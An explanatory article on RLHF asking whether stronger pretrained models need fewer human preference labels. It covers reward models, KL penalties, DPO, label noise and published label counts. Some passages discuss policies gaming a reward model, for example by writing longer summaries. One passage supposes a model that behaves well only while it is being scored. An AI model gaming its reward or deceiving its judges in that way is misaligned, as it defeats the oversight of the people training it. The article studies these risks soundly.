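# Does a stronger pretrained model need fewer human preference labels, and where do labels still limit training?

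## What is a human preference label, and what does training do with it?

A human preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a person judged better. Developers of large language models collect these labels after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They then use the labels to steer the model towards the answers people want, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert estimates in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that getting the most out of human data costs hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. Labelers also make mistakes and disagree with each other. It therefore matters whether better pretrained models need fewer labels.

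### One prompt, from pretraining to a choice

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and published sample outputs from each stage of training. In one post, a 20-year-old woman with two jobs explains that she forgot to give one boss her schedule from the other job and got no shifts that week. She asks how to make amends.

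Training starts with pretraining, in which a program feeds the model a very large amount of text and, at each token (a word or a piece of one), adjusts the model to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens this way, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026). A pretrained model, or base model, writes fluent text, but nothing in its training marks which summaries are good. Stiennon and colleagues showed a pretrained model some example posts with summaries, followed by the post about the schedule. The model's summary was "I royally screwed up and I don't know what to do." A human judge gave it 7 out of 7 for accuracy, 3 for coverage and 2 overall.

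The next stage uses demonstrations, which are example answers that a person has written or chosen. Here the model trained to imitate the summaries that Reddit users had added to their own posts. This helped only slightly on the schedule post. The new summary mentioned the forgotten schedule but incorrectly said that the writer was scheduled for the wrong week, and it scored 3 overall. Stiennon and colleagues point out that the imitation objective does not distinguish between an invented fact and a slightly odd choice of synonym.

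A preference label records which of two outputs a person judged better. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so it can write many different summaries of one post. Suppose the researchers sample two. Summary A correctly reports that the writer got no shifts, and summary B has her working the wrong week. The judges in this project first wrote down what they understood from each summary alone, then compared the two and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. Training used only which summary they preferred, which for this post was A.

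A preference label records which of two answers a person preferred, but not why, or whether the preferred answer is good. Lambert notes that both answers in a pair can be wrong and that a model can still learn from the comparison. Preference labels are useful because comparing answers is easier than writing them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observe that qualities such as tone, politeness and safety are hard to pin down in a single correct answer, but people can often tell which of two answers does better on them.

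### From choices to scores

A few thousand choices about particular pairs cannot by themselves guide a model through answers nobody has compared. So developers train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. Stiennon and colleagues made theirs from the imitation-trained summariser by adding a new output that yields a single number for a post and a summary. Nobody tells the reward model what that number should be. Training only makes the differences between scores predict the judges' choices, through a formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model:

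P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A scores 1 point higher, exp(−1) is about 0.37 and the probability is 1/1.37, or about 73%. A lead of 0.2 gives 1/1.82, or about 55%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. The researchers could therefore choose any zero point, and they set it so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

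For each label, training reduces a loss equal to −log of the probability that the reward model assigned to the recorded choice. The gradient of this loss with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of one minus that probability. If the model assigned 73% probability to one choice, a label recording that choice produces a gradient of magnitude 0.27, and a label recording the opposite choice produces one of 0.73. Labels that were unlikely under the model therefore produce larger gradients, whether the model or the judge was mistaken.

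The formula also explains why close pairs give unreliable labels. Zeng and colleagues derive it from a picture of the judge. Each answer has a real value to her, but at the moment of judging she perceives that value plus a random disturbance, and she picks whichever total is larger. If the disturbances are independent and follow a particular distribution (the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve), the Bradley-Terry formula follows exactly. Their typical size does not depend on how far apart the answers are. When the real gap is wide they rarely matter, and when it is narrow they nearly decide the outcome, however careful the judge. Working the formula through for three gaps gives these figures:

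| Lead of A over B | One judge picks A | Two judges agree | Majority of three picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 50% | 57% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 82% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% | 99% |

Agreement between real judges fits this picture. In the summarisation project, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient judges on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best judges on the easiest. Even the researchers, who had written the instructions, agreed with one another only about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, though they agreed about 95% of the time where they had discussed the comparisons together. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to general instructions, and its trained judges agreed 72.6% of the time. Reward models are also less accurate on hard pairs. In *Llama 2* (2023),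 their accuracy was highest where people had marked one answer "significantly better" and fell steadily as the two answers became more similar.

Liu and colleagues' running example is an easy pair. Two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered Jacob Zuma, and the other answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added a reminder to check for changes. The judge preferred the second answer.

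Some disagreement between judges reflects real differences in preference rather than mistakes. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that all judges share one score for each answer, but real judges differ in expertise, attention and values. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats a label as one random draw from the preferences of a whole population. Under this view, 45 people in 100 may really prefer the other answer in a 55% pair. More labels would then measure the split more precisely but not remove it.

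### Training the policy, and the KL budget

The last stage trains the model that writes the answers, called the policy, which starts as a copy of the imitation-trained model. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (usually proximal policy optimisation, PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable. No person looks at these answers, so a fixed set of labels can guide training on a very large number of new answers.

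After training, the policy from Stiennon and colleagues wrote a summary of the schedule post that got the missing shifts right and scored 5 overall, compared with 6 for the poster's own summary. Training can have a large effect. Judges preferred answers from Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), to those from the original GPT-3, with 175 billion.

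The reward model, though, is reliable only on answers similar to the ones people compared. Developers therefore limit how far the policy moves from the starting model, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. To estimate it, they take answers the policy has written, calculate how many times more probable each is under the policy than under the starting model, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero if the policy has not changed. During training, they subtract from each answer's reward an amount proportional to its log ratio. Stiennon and colleagues used a rate of 0.05 in their main runs, so a summary that had become 100 times as probable as at the start lost 0.23 points. The penalty also discourages the policy from giving the same kind of answer to everything.

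Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe KL distance as a resource to be spent, and researchers now speak of a KL budget. In practice, the penalty discourages distance rather than setting a fixed limit. When Stiennon and colleagues lowered the penalty from 0.10 to 0.05 against the same reward model, the policy's final distance rose from 3.8 to 19. Sampling 64 summaries and keeping the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-n, gives a distance of only 3.2, but distances are comparable only within one method, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further than best-of-n does for a similar improvement.

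Moving the policy too far from its starting model leads to overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers stalls or falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Stiennon and colleagues demonstrated it with human judges by training a series of policies harder and harder against an early reward model. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preference. At a distance of 250 from the starting model, the garbled summary of a post about a broken fridge included "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???"

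Even a good reward model can be exploited in this way. When judges had improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the project's 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. A policy can exploit this bias towards length to score higher by writing longer summaries that are no better.

Measuring the effect precisely with people would take too many labels, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead and treated its scores, called gold scores, as correct. They trained smaller reward models on labels from the large one and optimised against the smaller models. With best-of-n selection, the gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL distance and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score rises until d = α/(2β), then declines. Reinforcement learning gave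 a similar rise and fall, with a logarithm in the formula. In their setup, the KL penalty did not improve the best gold score at a given KL distance. It had an effect like stopping the training early, though they warn that this finding may depend on the training settings.

### Leaving out the reward model, or the judge

The separate reward model is optional. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) builds on the known result that, for any reward function and KL penalty β, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Any policy therefore implies a reward, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its starting probability, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between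 two answers' rewards, so the shared term cancels.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore replaces the reward scores with the policy's own log ratios and trains on the labels directly. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of summary A and halved that of B. The implied reward difference is 0.1 × log 4, about 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% chance of preferring A. Training continues to push the two apart, and pushes hardest on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. DPO needs the same labels as ordinary RLHF but no separate reward model or reinforcement learning step. It is still prone to overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods.

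For some tasks, a program can replace the judge. A unit test runs a piece of code and compares its output with the expected one, and a proof checker verifies every step of a formal proof. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) lists reinforcement learning with such verifiable rewards alongside RLHF as the techniques that have proved effective after pretraining. The program's result can serve directly as the reward, or it can be used to create preference pairs in which a correct solution is preferred and an incorrect one is rejected. Lambert gives the example of a request for a poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g. A few lines of code can check the first letters but not whether the poem is good.

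Summaries have the same problem. ROUGE, a standard automatic measure, counts the overlap in wording between a summary and a reference text. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, it agreed with the judges about 57% of the time on summaries from the imitation-trained models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the models trained with human feedback.

### Two kinds of wrong label

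Human judges make two kinds of error, with very different consequences. Random label error is made up of independent mistakes on individual labels, such as a tired judge clicking on the wrong answer. Developers can try to detect it, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes a way to infer how attentive each user is from their past choices. Developers can also average it out by using several judges. In the summarisation project, the majority view of three judges agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single judge.

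Systematic label error follows a pattern that a model can learn. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a judge who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. If many judges share this habit, another thousand labels from them will only train the reward model more strongly to score confident answers higher, and a majority vote will repeat the error. A policy trained with that reward model then learns to sound confident.

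### Three ways to need people less

The claim that stronger pretrained models need less human labelling can mean several things. A stronger model might reach the same quality with fewer labels, which experimenters can test by training models of different sizes on the same sets of labels. It might reach that quality with a larger share of wrong labels, which they can test by corrupting some labels on purpose. Or it might need no human judges, because a checker or another model judges the answers, or because the pretrained model can already tell good answers from bad.

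Labels may still limit training even when a model needs fewer of them. A model that learns what judges want from a few hundred comparisons may learn their shared bias just as quickly. A model may also need no human labels for programming problems, where tests can check its answers, but still need them for summarizing someone's trouble at work.

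## Why would a stronger pretrained model need fewer labels?

The main reason to expect a stronger model to need fewer labels is that pretraining may already have done most of the work. The argument has four steps:

1. A capable pretrained model already represents concepts such as "helpful", "true" and "harmless", because it needs them to predict what people write.
2. Labels therefore only have to indicate which concept the developers want the model to act on.
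3. Indicating a concept takes far less information than teaching one.
4. So the need for labels falls as models improve, and scattered mistakes do little harm, because they do not point consistently towards any other concept.

The internet contains many complaints about inaccurate summaries, along with corrections of them, so a model that predicts this text well probably has some internal representation of accuracy. It does not write accurate summaries by default, because much of the text it imitates is inaccurate. But a modest number of comparisons in which people prefer the accurate summary, as with the post about the missing work schedule, might be enough to change that.

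Researchers use "elicitation" to mean training that brings out a concept or skill the pretrained model already has. Teaching gives the model information or a skill it did not have. Suppose an employer wants summaries of shift requests to use staff codes that appear in no public document. Pretraining on public text cannot supply those codes, so the model has to learn them from examples.

### Reasons to expect few labels, and reasons to expect many

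Developers may also need few labels because they can train a model in many rounds, and careful labels may matter only in the last few. A model could learn from unlabelled text how people evaluate answers, and then need only a handful of human labels to learn to aim for answers people would rate highly. In the extreme case, a model that fully understood the short instruction "do what people intend" would need little else.

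However, reinforcement learning extracts little information from each attempt. Algorithms that start from scratch need tens or hundreds of millions of samples to learn to play simple video games very well. The formulas that predict the performance of models trained from scratch have separate terms for model size and amount of data, so even an infinitely large model would need some minimum amount of data. Those formulas do not cover pretrained models, but some minimum must apply to them too. Schemes in which a model does most of the judging may be unstable, and a model with detailed information about its own evaluation can exploit it more easily. People will also want models to do harder and more specialised work, which takes more information to specify. For example, Google trains its professional search raters with a handbook of about 200 pages that explains what makes a search result good.

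The number of labels matters partly because it determines how developers can prevent labelling mistakes. Some mistakes happen because a task is too hard for people to judge. These reward a model for deceiving its judges, and they get worse as models become more capable. Others happen because a judge hurries, misreads the instructions or sabotages the labels. These mundane mistakes can do as much damage if they favour bad behaviour, and they can be systematic, for instance when every judge misreads the same instruction.

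If training takes a million labels, developers have to delegate the judging, so they must select and train judges, check their work and guard against sabotage. If it takes a few hundred, experts can examine every label, and developers could even consult the public about them. Most projects can combine the two approaches. A quality-quantity curve describes how many labels a project has at each level of quality, and developers need to know how likely training is to succeed with a given curve. A few hundred hours of human judging would be a small cost for any developer. Early RLHF projects used thousands of hours, and developers could afford far more than that if human labelling made up even 1% of the cost of training a large model.

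### The argument in bits

Suppose a pretrained model represents 1,024 candidate concepts of a good answer, and each is equally likely to be the one the developers want. Identifying that one takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. If every label is correct, and each labeled pair of answers rules out half of the remaining candidates, ten labels leave a single concept.

Now suppose each label is right only 75% of the time. A label that is right with probability q carries at most 1 − H(q) bits, where

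H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

For q = 0.75, H is about 0.81, so a label carries at most 0.19 bits and the developers need at least about 53 labels. The errors make each label about five times less informative, but with enough labels the developers can still identify the wanted concept, because it agrees with three quarters of the labels on average, while a concept that ranks half the pairs differently agrees with only half.

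Doubling the number of candidates adds one bit, or about five labels, so a million candidates would require only about 106 labels. Label accuracy matters much more. A single judge picks the better of two answers whose scores differ by 0.2 about 55% of the time, and at that accuracy the minimum for 1,024 candidates is nearly 1,400 labels.

Fifty-three labels is a lower bound because the calculation relies on favourable assumptions. One is that every pair divides the candidates evenly. If the remaining candidates always split nine to one, a label with the same error rate provides at most 0.07 bits, and the minimum rises to about 143 labels. A pair on which all the candidates agree provides no information. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent and that the learner uses each label perfectly, although ordinary training does not use labels perfectly. The most important assumption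 is that the wanted concept is among the 1,024 candidates. If it is missing, training will favour whichever candidate fits the labels best, and more labels will only strengthen that choice.

A binary label can provide at most one bit on average, but a single label can provide much more. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) describes an example that only one candidate rule fits. If only one of the 1,024 concepts preferred answer A to answer B, an error-free label for A would provide all 10 bits at once. That label would occur only once in 1,024 times, so the pair would provide about 0.011 bits on average.

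A demonstration can carry more information than a preference label because a label only picks between two answers. Donoway and colleagues point out that a model could reasonably respond to "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "2 × 2" or "A simple addition problem". A single demonstration may be enough to show which kind of response the developers want.

### Measuring elicitation and teaching

The same researchers propose a way to measure how much a model learns from its training data. In their setup, Alice has a set of prompts with their correct answers, while Bob has only the prompts. Both have the same model. Alice sends Bob the answers one at a time, using the model's predictions to compress them. An answer the model gave a 50% probability takes one bit to send, and an answer it gave 94% takes about 0.09 bits. After each answer, both update their models in the same way. The excess description length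 is the total number of bits Alice sends, minus the number it would take to send the same number of new answers using the final model.

If encoding 100 answers takes 60 bits in total, and encoding each new answer after training takes 0.4 bits, the excess is 60 − (100 × 0.4) = 20 bits. This excess is the information from the training data that helps the model with new cases. If the answers are random, a model can memorise them but gets no better at predicting new ones, and the excess is zero on average.

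Teaching tends to need more examples because a task can have many separate parts. Donoway and colleagues compare teaching to collecting a full set of coupons. If a task involves 100 unrelated facts and each example shows one at random, a learner needs about 519 examples on average to see them all. But if a model already has 100 rules and only has to find out which one to apply, seven error-free binary labels are enough, provided that each label eliminates about half of the remaining rules.

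*Bits That Count* applied this measure to several model families, on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and instruction following. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and in many cases a few bits from one example were enough to reach a large share of a model's best performance. These results strongly support the third step of the argument, but they come from training on example answers, not on preference labels.

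### How pretraining stretches a small dataset

Two older lines of research tried to put numbers on the benefit of pretraining. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained some models to predict Python code from scratch, and others first on English text and then on Python. They calculated how much additional Python a model trained from scratch would have needed to match a pretrained model of the same size. When Python was scarce, this amount followed a simple formula:

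D_T = k × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

Here D_T is the amount of data that pretraining effectively supplied, D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning (both in characters), N is the number of parameters and k is about 19,000. In one case, a model with 40 million parameters was fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, and pretraining effectively supplied about 1,000 times that amount.

A model ten times larger gets about 2.4 times as much benefit from pretraining (10^0.38). Fine-tuning on 100 times as much Python has nearly the same effect, a factor of 2.3 (100^0.18). Hernandez and colleagues therefore equate a tenfold increase in model size with a hundredfold increase in fine-tuning data. This ratio does not imply an equally large saving in labels, because it is high partly as a result of how slowly extra fine-tuning data increased the benefit from pretraining.

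The formula also describes only one kind of transfer, from text to Python, in models that learned by predicting the next token, not from human judgments. When Python was plentiful, pretraining made the smallest models worse than models trained from scratch, an effect the researchers call ossification. They say such measurements would be useful for expensive data such as human preferences between summaries, but they did not test that kind of data.

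Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, asked whether enough pretraining could make fine-tuning data unnecessary. He fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters from 15 different points in its pretraining, on five datasets, and fitted the formula

loss = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

where p is the amount of pretraining, f is the amount of fine-tuning data and E is the loss that no training can remove. More pretraining shrinks the first term in the brackets towards zero but leaves G, which Barnett calls the transfer gap. G was only 0.17 for recent mathematics papers, but 2.57 for an encyclopedia about an invented universe. Pretraining can teach a model how biographies work, but not the details of people who do not exist. Even with unlimited pretraining, Barnett's fitted values imply that halving the remaining avoidable loss on the encyclopedia would take about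 280 times as much fine-tuning data. A company's own rules about what its model should refuse may resemble the encyclopedia more than the mathematics papers.

### Larger models need smaller changes

The other line of research measured how much of a model has to change. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, froze a model's original parameters θ₀ and trained only a short list of d numbers, v. A fixed random projection P spread these numbers across the whole model:

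θ = θ₀ + P(v)

They then looked for the smallest d that reached 90% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning, and used it as an estimate of the task's intrinsic dimension. If ordinary fine-tuning gave 85% accuracy, for example, the target was 76.5%. They tested early language models on two tasks, recognising paraphrased sentences and recognising duplicate questions:

| Model | Numbers needed for paraphrases | Numbers needed for duplicate questions |
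|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

The larger version needed fewer numbers in every case, and the trend held across more than a dozen models. Those models differed in how their developers had trained them, so size may not be the only cause. Aghajanyan and colleagues got cleaner evidence about pretraining itself by retraining RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measuring it every 10,000 updates. The intrinsic dimension of the tasks kept falling, although the model had never trained on them.

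They also linked intrinsic dimension, d, to the number of labelled examples, m. For a model trained in this restricted way, the error rate on new examples is at most the error rate on the training examples plus a term proportional to √(d/m). That term stays the same if m changes in proportion to d, so reducing d from 896 to 207 would allow about 4.3 times fewer labels. However, this is an upper limit on error with an unspecified constant, and it does not predict how many labels a real project needs. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) obtains tighter bounds by compressing what a model learns into a few numbers, or even one.

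Later experiments found the same pattern in modern models. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reported that training just 13 parameters (26 bytes) raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on grade-school maths problems from 76% to 91%. Larger Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters to get within 5% of full fine-tuning.

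Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. Some of the gain may have little to do with mathematics, since the same model scored 88.2% without any further training in a second evaluation with a different set-up. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. All of these tests were on mathematics.

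### A small change can still take many labels

The 13 parameters hold 208 bits, but Morris and colleagues used about 90,000 labels to find them. They made three passes through 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, and a program checked every answer. The size of the final change limits how much information training has to deliver, but finding that change can take many more labels than it has bits.

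*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, helps explain the difference. It estimates that each attempt in reinforcement learning yields roughly one bit of information, however long the answer is, while an example answer can yield information at every token. One of the company's training runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so it yielded at most about 320,000 bits. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) calls it puzzling that such a sparse signal works so well. Elicitation would explain this, because a few bits are enough if the pretrained model can already do the task some of the time. But the number of labels can remain high, because many attempts repeat what earlier ones showed.

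The same issue affects the most direct measurement of how much pretrained models have left to learn. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that models acquire nearly all their knowledge and abilities in pretraining. An early experiment with only 1,000 demonstrations supported it, but critics replied that performance often keeps improving well beyond a few examples. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) tried to settle the dispute by asking how short a program could be and still make a pretrained model reach a given score. The program could contain a prompt, compressed training data or changes to the model.

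A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on grade-school maths. The pretrained models in the study had started at between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised the score to 78.4%. But SmolLM3, a smaller model, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best score. Both sides of the dispute were therefore partly right, since a small program can produce the first large improvement, but the last few points can require a much larger one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the length of the final program, not the data used to search for it, so finding a half-kilobyte program may still take a large labelled dataset.

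### Is the concept there, and do the labels single it out?

There is good evidence that a pretrained model has already learned simple concepts. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes training a model to associate a new word with short answers. The model's answers had averaged 303 words, and the training examples averaged 41. Using the new word closed about 95% of that gap, but asking for short answers in an ordinary prompt worked equally well. Some skills also seem to be present before anyone trains for them. In *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), researchers found a direction in one model's internal activity associated with mathematical reasoning and transferred it to another pretrained model. This brought the second model close to the performance of its post-trained version without additional training.

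It is harder to tell whether a model has a concept that it does not display. Donoway and colleagues note that a hidden ability and a missing one can produce exactly the same scores before training. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes a test in which researchers train a random fraction of a model's parameters for 100 steps and compare the result with training all of them. They repeat this on similar models that they believe lack the behaviour. If the behaviour emerges from training a much smaller fraction of the parameters than in these controls, the model probably had it already.

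Even if a pretrained model represents the wanted concept, a similar concept may be more prominent. Suppose pretraining has made "sounds accurate" 1,000 times more likely than "is accurate" to guide the model's answers. On a pair where the two concepts disagree, a label that is right 75% of the time triples the odds in favour of accuracy when it is right and cuts them to a third when it is wrong. On average, it takes about 13 such labels to make the two concepts equally likely. If they disagree on only one pair in 100, that means about 1,300 labels in total. A stronger model may reduce this problem by representing accuracy more clearly, but it may also worsen it by representing more concepts that differ from accuracy only in rare cases.

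If the intended concept and a neighbouring one agree on every training example, no number of labels on such examples will separate them. Many policies can fit the same labels perfectly and still behave differently on new prompts, so a model may learn the neighbouring concept instead. Separating the two requires new kinds of examples, on which the concepts disagree and judges can tell which answer is right.

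A capable model could also give the answers judges prefer only because they score well, and stop when nobody is scoring its answers. During training, it would look the same as a model that has the objective the judges want. Developers could start training on human preferences earlier, before the model can follow such a strategy, but it may not yet represent the intended concept well enough then for a few labels to pick it out.

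## How many human labels have been used, and how far have AI labels replaced them?

Published counts of human preference labels rose from 700 comparisons for a simulated robot in 2017 to more than 1.4 million for Meta's family of chat models in 2023. Developers should instead need fewer human labels as their models improve if pretraining already supplies the concepts that judges care about. In 2024 the chip maker NVIDIA trained a much larger model with only about 10,000 human preference labels, but a reward model trained on those labels then supplied most of several hundred thousand additional labels.

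### The published counts

The earliest count comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used networks with no pretraining. People watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari player and chose the better behaviour. With 700 labels per task, the robots did nearly as well as when they trained on the task's true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 labels each and gave more mixed results. A backflip, which had no ready-made reward, took 900 labels and less than an hour of human time. Since the networks had no prior knowledge, these low counts reflect how narrow the tasks were.

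In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a pretrained model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. They used 5,000 labels per style. Each label recorded which of four continuations a person judged best. People preferred the fine-tuned model's continuations to the original model's 86% of the time, and using 20,000 labels brought no clear improvement. When trained to summarize with 60,000 labels, the same GPT-2 model learned mainly to copy well-chosen sentences. The labelers may have encouraged this, because some checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

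Stiennon and colleagues used 64,832 comparisons to train models to summarize Reddit posts, in addition to roughly 117,000 summaries written by the posters. Ouyang and colleagues later trained models to follow many kinds of instructions, using demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and rankings of answers to 33,000. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per ranking and between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs in total.

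Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic collected about 162,000 comparisons in three rounds for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 118,000 for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect and use such data, points out that the reward models were first trained on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, with users' upvotes as the preference. These free human judgments are not included in the 162,000. Later in 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues kept human labels for helpfulness in *Constitutional AI* but used a model to produce all the labels for harmlessness.

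Meta's count for *Llama 2* is by far the highest, at 1,418,091 human comparisons and 27,540 demonstrations. Meta also used public datasets containing another 1.5 million comparisons, more than two-thirds of them from Stack Exchange.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are much smaller. The first, *HelpSteer* (2023), contains 37,120 samples, for which about 200 people in the United States rated answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) reports using about 20,000 human-annotated items to align the model, half of them demonstrations and half from a second dataset, HelpSteer2. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) contains 40,476 samples, up from 9,125 in the comparison version of HelpSteer2.

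| Source | Largest model (parameters) | Task | Human comparisons | Human demonstrations | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues (2017) | No pretrained model | Simulated robots; Atari games | 700 per robot task; 5,500 per game | None | None |
| Ziegler and colleagues (2019) | 774 million | Story style; summaries | 5,000 per style; 60,000 for summaries (best of four) | None | None |
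| Stiennon and colleagues (2020) | 6.7 billion | Reddit summaries | 64,832 | About 117,000 existing summaries | None |
| Ouyang and colleagues (2022) | 175 billion | General instructions | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | About 13,000 | None |
| Bai and colleagues, first assistant (2022) | 52 billion | Helpful and harmless chat | About 162,000 | None | None |
| Bai and colleagues, Constitutional AI (2022) | 52 billion | Helpful and harmless chat | 135,296, all for helpfulness | None | 182,831, all for harmlessness |
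| *Llama 2* (2023) | 70 billion | Chat | 1,418,091, plus public datasets | 27,540 | Up to 33,139 synthetic pairs from a public dataset |
| *HelpSteer* (2023) | Open dataset | Chat | 37,120 rated samples | None | None |
| *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) | 340 billion | Chat, code, mathematics | About 10,000 | About 10,000 | Most of two sets of 160,000 and 300,000 pairs |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) | Open dataset | Chat, code, science, many languages | 40,476 | None | None |

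OpenAI and Anthropic published label counts for their early work, but Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that nobody outside the developers knows the balance of human and AI labels behind the latest models. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model has come with its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Smaller research projects still publish counts. For example, *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 18,891 comparisons from 1,819 people.

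### Why the rise does not settle the question

From 2017 to 2023, models grew stronger, but the range of tasks they were trained for also widened. The number of labels used can depend heavily on the task. Ziegler and colleagues used 12 times as many labels to train a model to summarize as to train the same pretrained model to write in a particular style. Later projects covered a much wider range of tasks, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* spans 14 programming languages and 13 natural languages. Even if models had become ten times more label-efficient over those years, label counts would still have risen if the range of tasks had widened faster.

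Labels also go out of date, because a reward model learns from the policy's current answers and training then changes how the policy answers. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start of training, one Atari agent learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. To keep their labels current, Meta's researchers collected comparisons in weekly batches and gathered new ones from the latest model before each round of training. A total of a million labels collected this way therefore includes some that replaced outdated ones.

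Improving a model can also make each label less informative. As Meta's models improved, annotators rated a growing share of answer pairs "negligibly better or unsure", and fewer pairs contained one answer that was significantly better. Labels on close pairs are unreliable, so developers need many more of them. A stronger pretrained model may therefore need few labels to become good, but many to improve slightly beyond that.

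The number of labels used also depends on budget. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, which would have cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. Lambert puts a smaller data contract today at $500,000. A developer with a large budget may keep buying labels as long as they bring any improvement, so the number it buys is closer to an upper limit on what the model needed than to the minimum.

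What counts as one label has also changed. Christiano and colleagues' judges took three to five seconds on average to compare two clips. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 people had to read two long research reports in full, choose one and write down the main reason, all to produce a single label. In Ouyang and colleagues' work, each ranking gave up to 36 pairwise comparisons, while Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison in which the judge expressed only the weakest preference. Adding these counts or taking their ratios is therefore a poor way to measure how much people contributed.

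A large set of labels can contain almost no information about the quality a developer wants. The 18,891 comparisons in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* were meant to train a model to explain whether a person or an AI had written a text. In a later test, people preferred the resulting model's explanations 62.2% of the time. But the labels reflected what people found convincing, which had very little to do with who wrote the text. In the training data, when the text was AI-written and the two explanations pointed in opposite directions, people had chosen the one pointing towards AI only 50.8% of the time.

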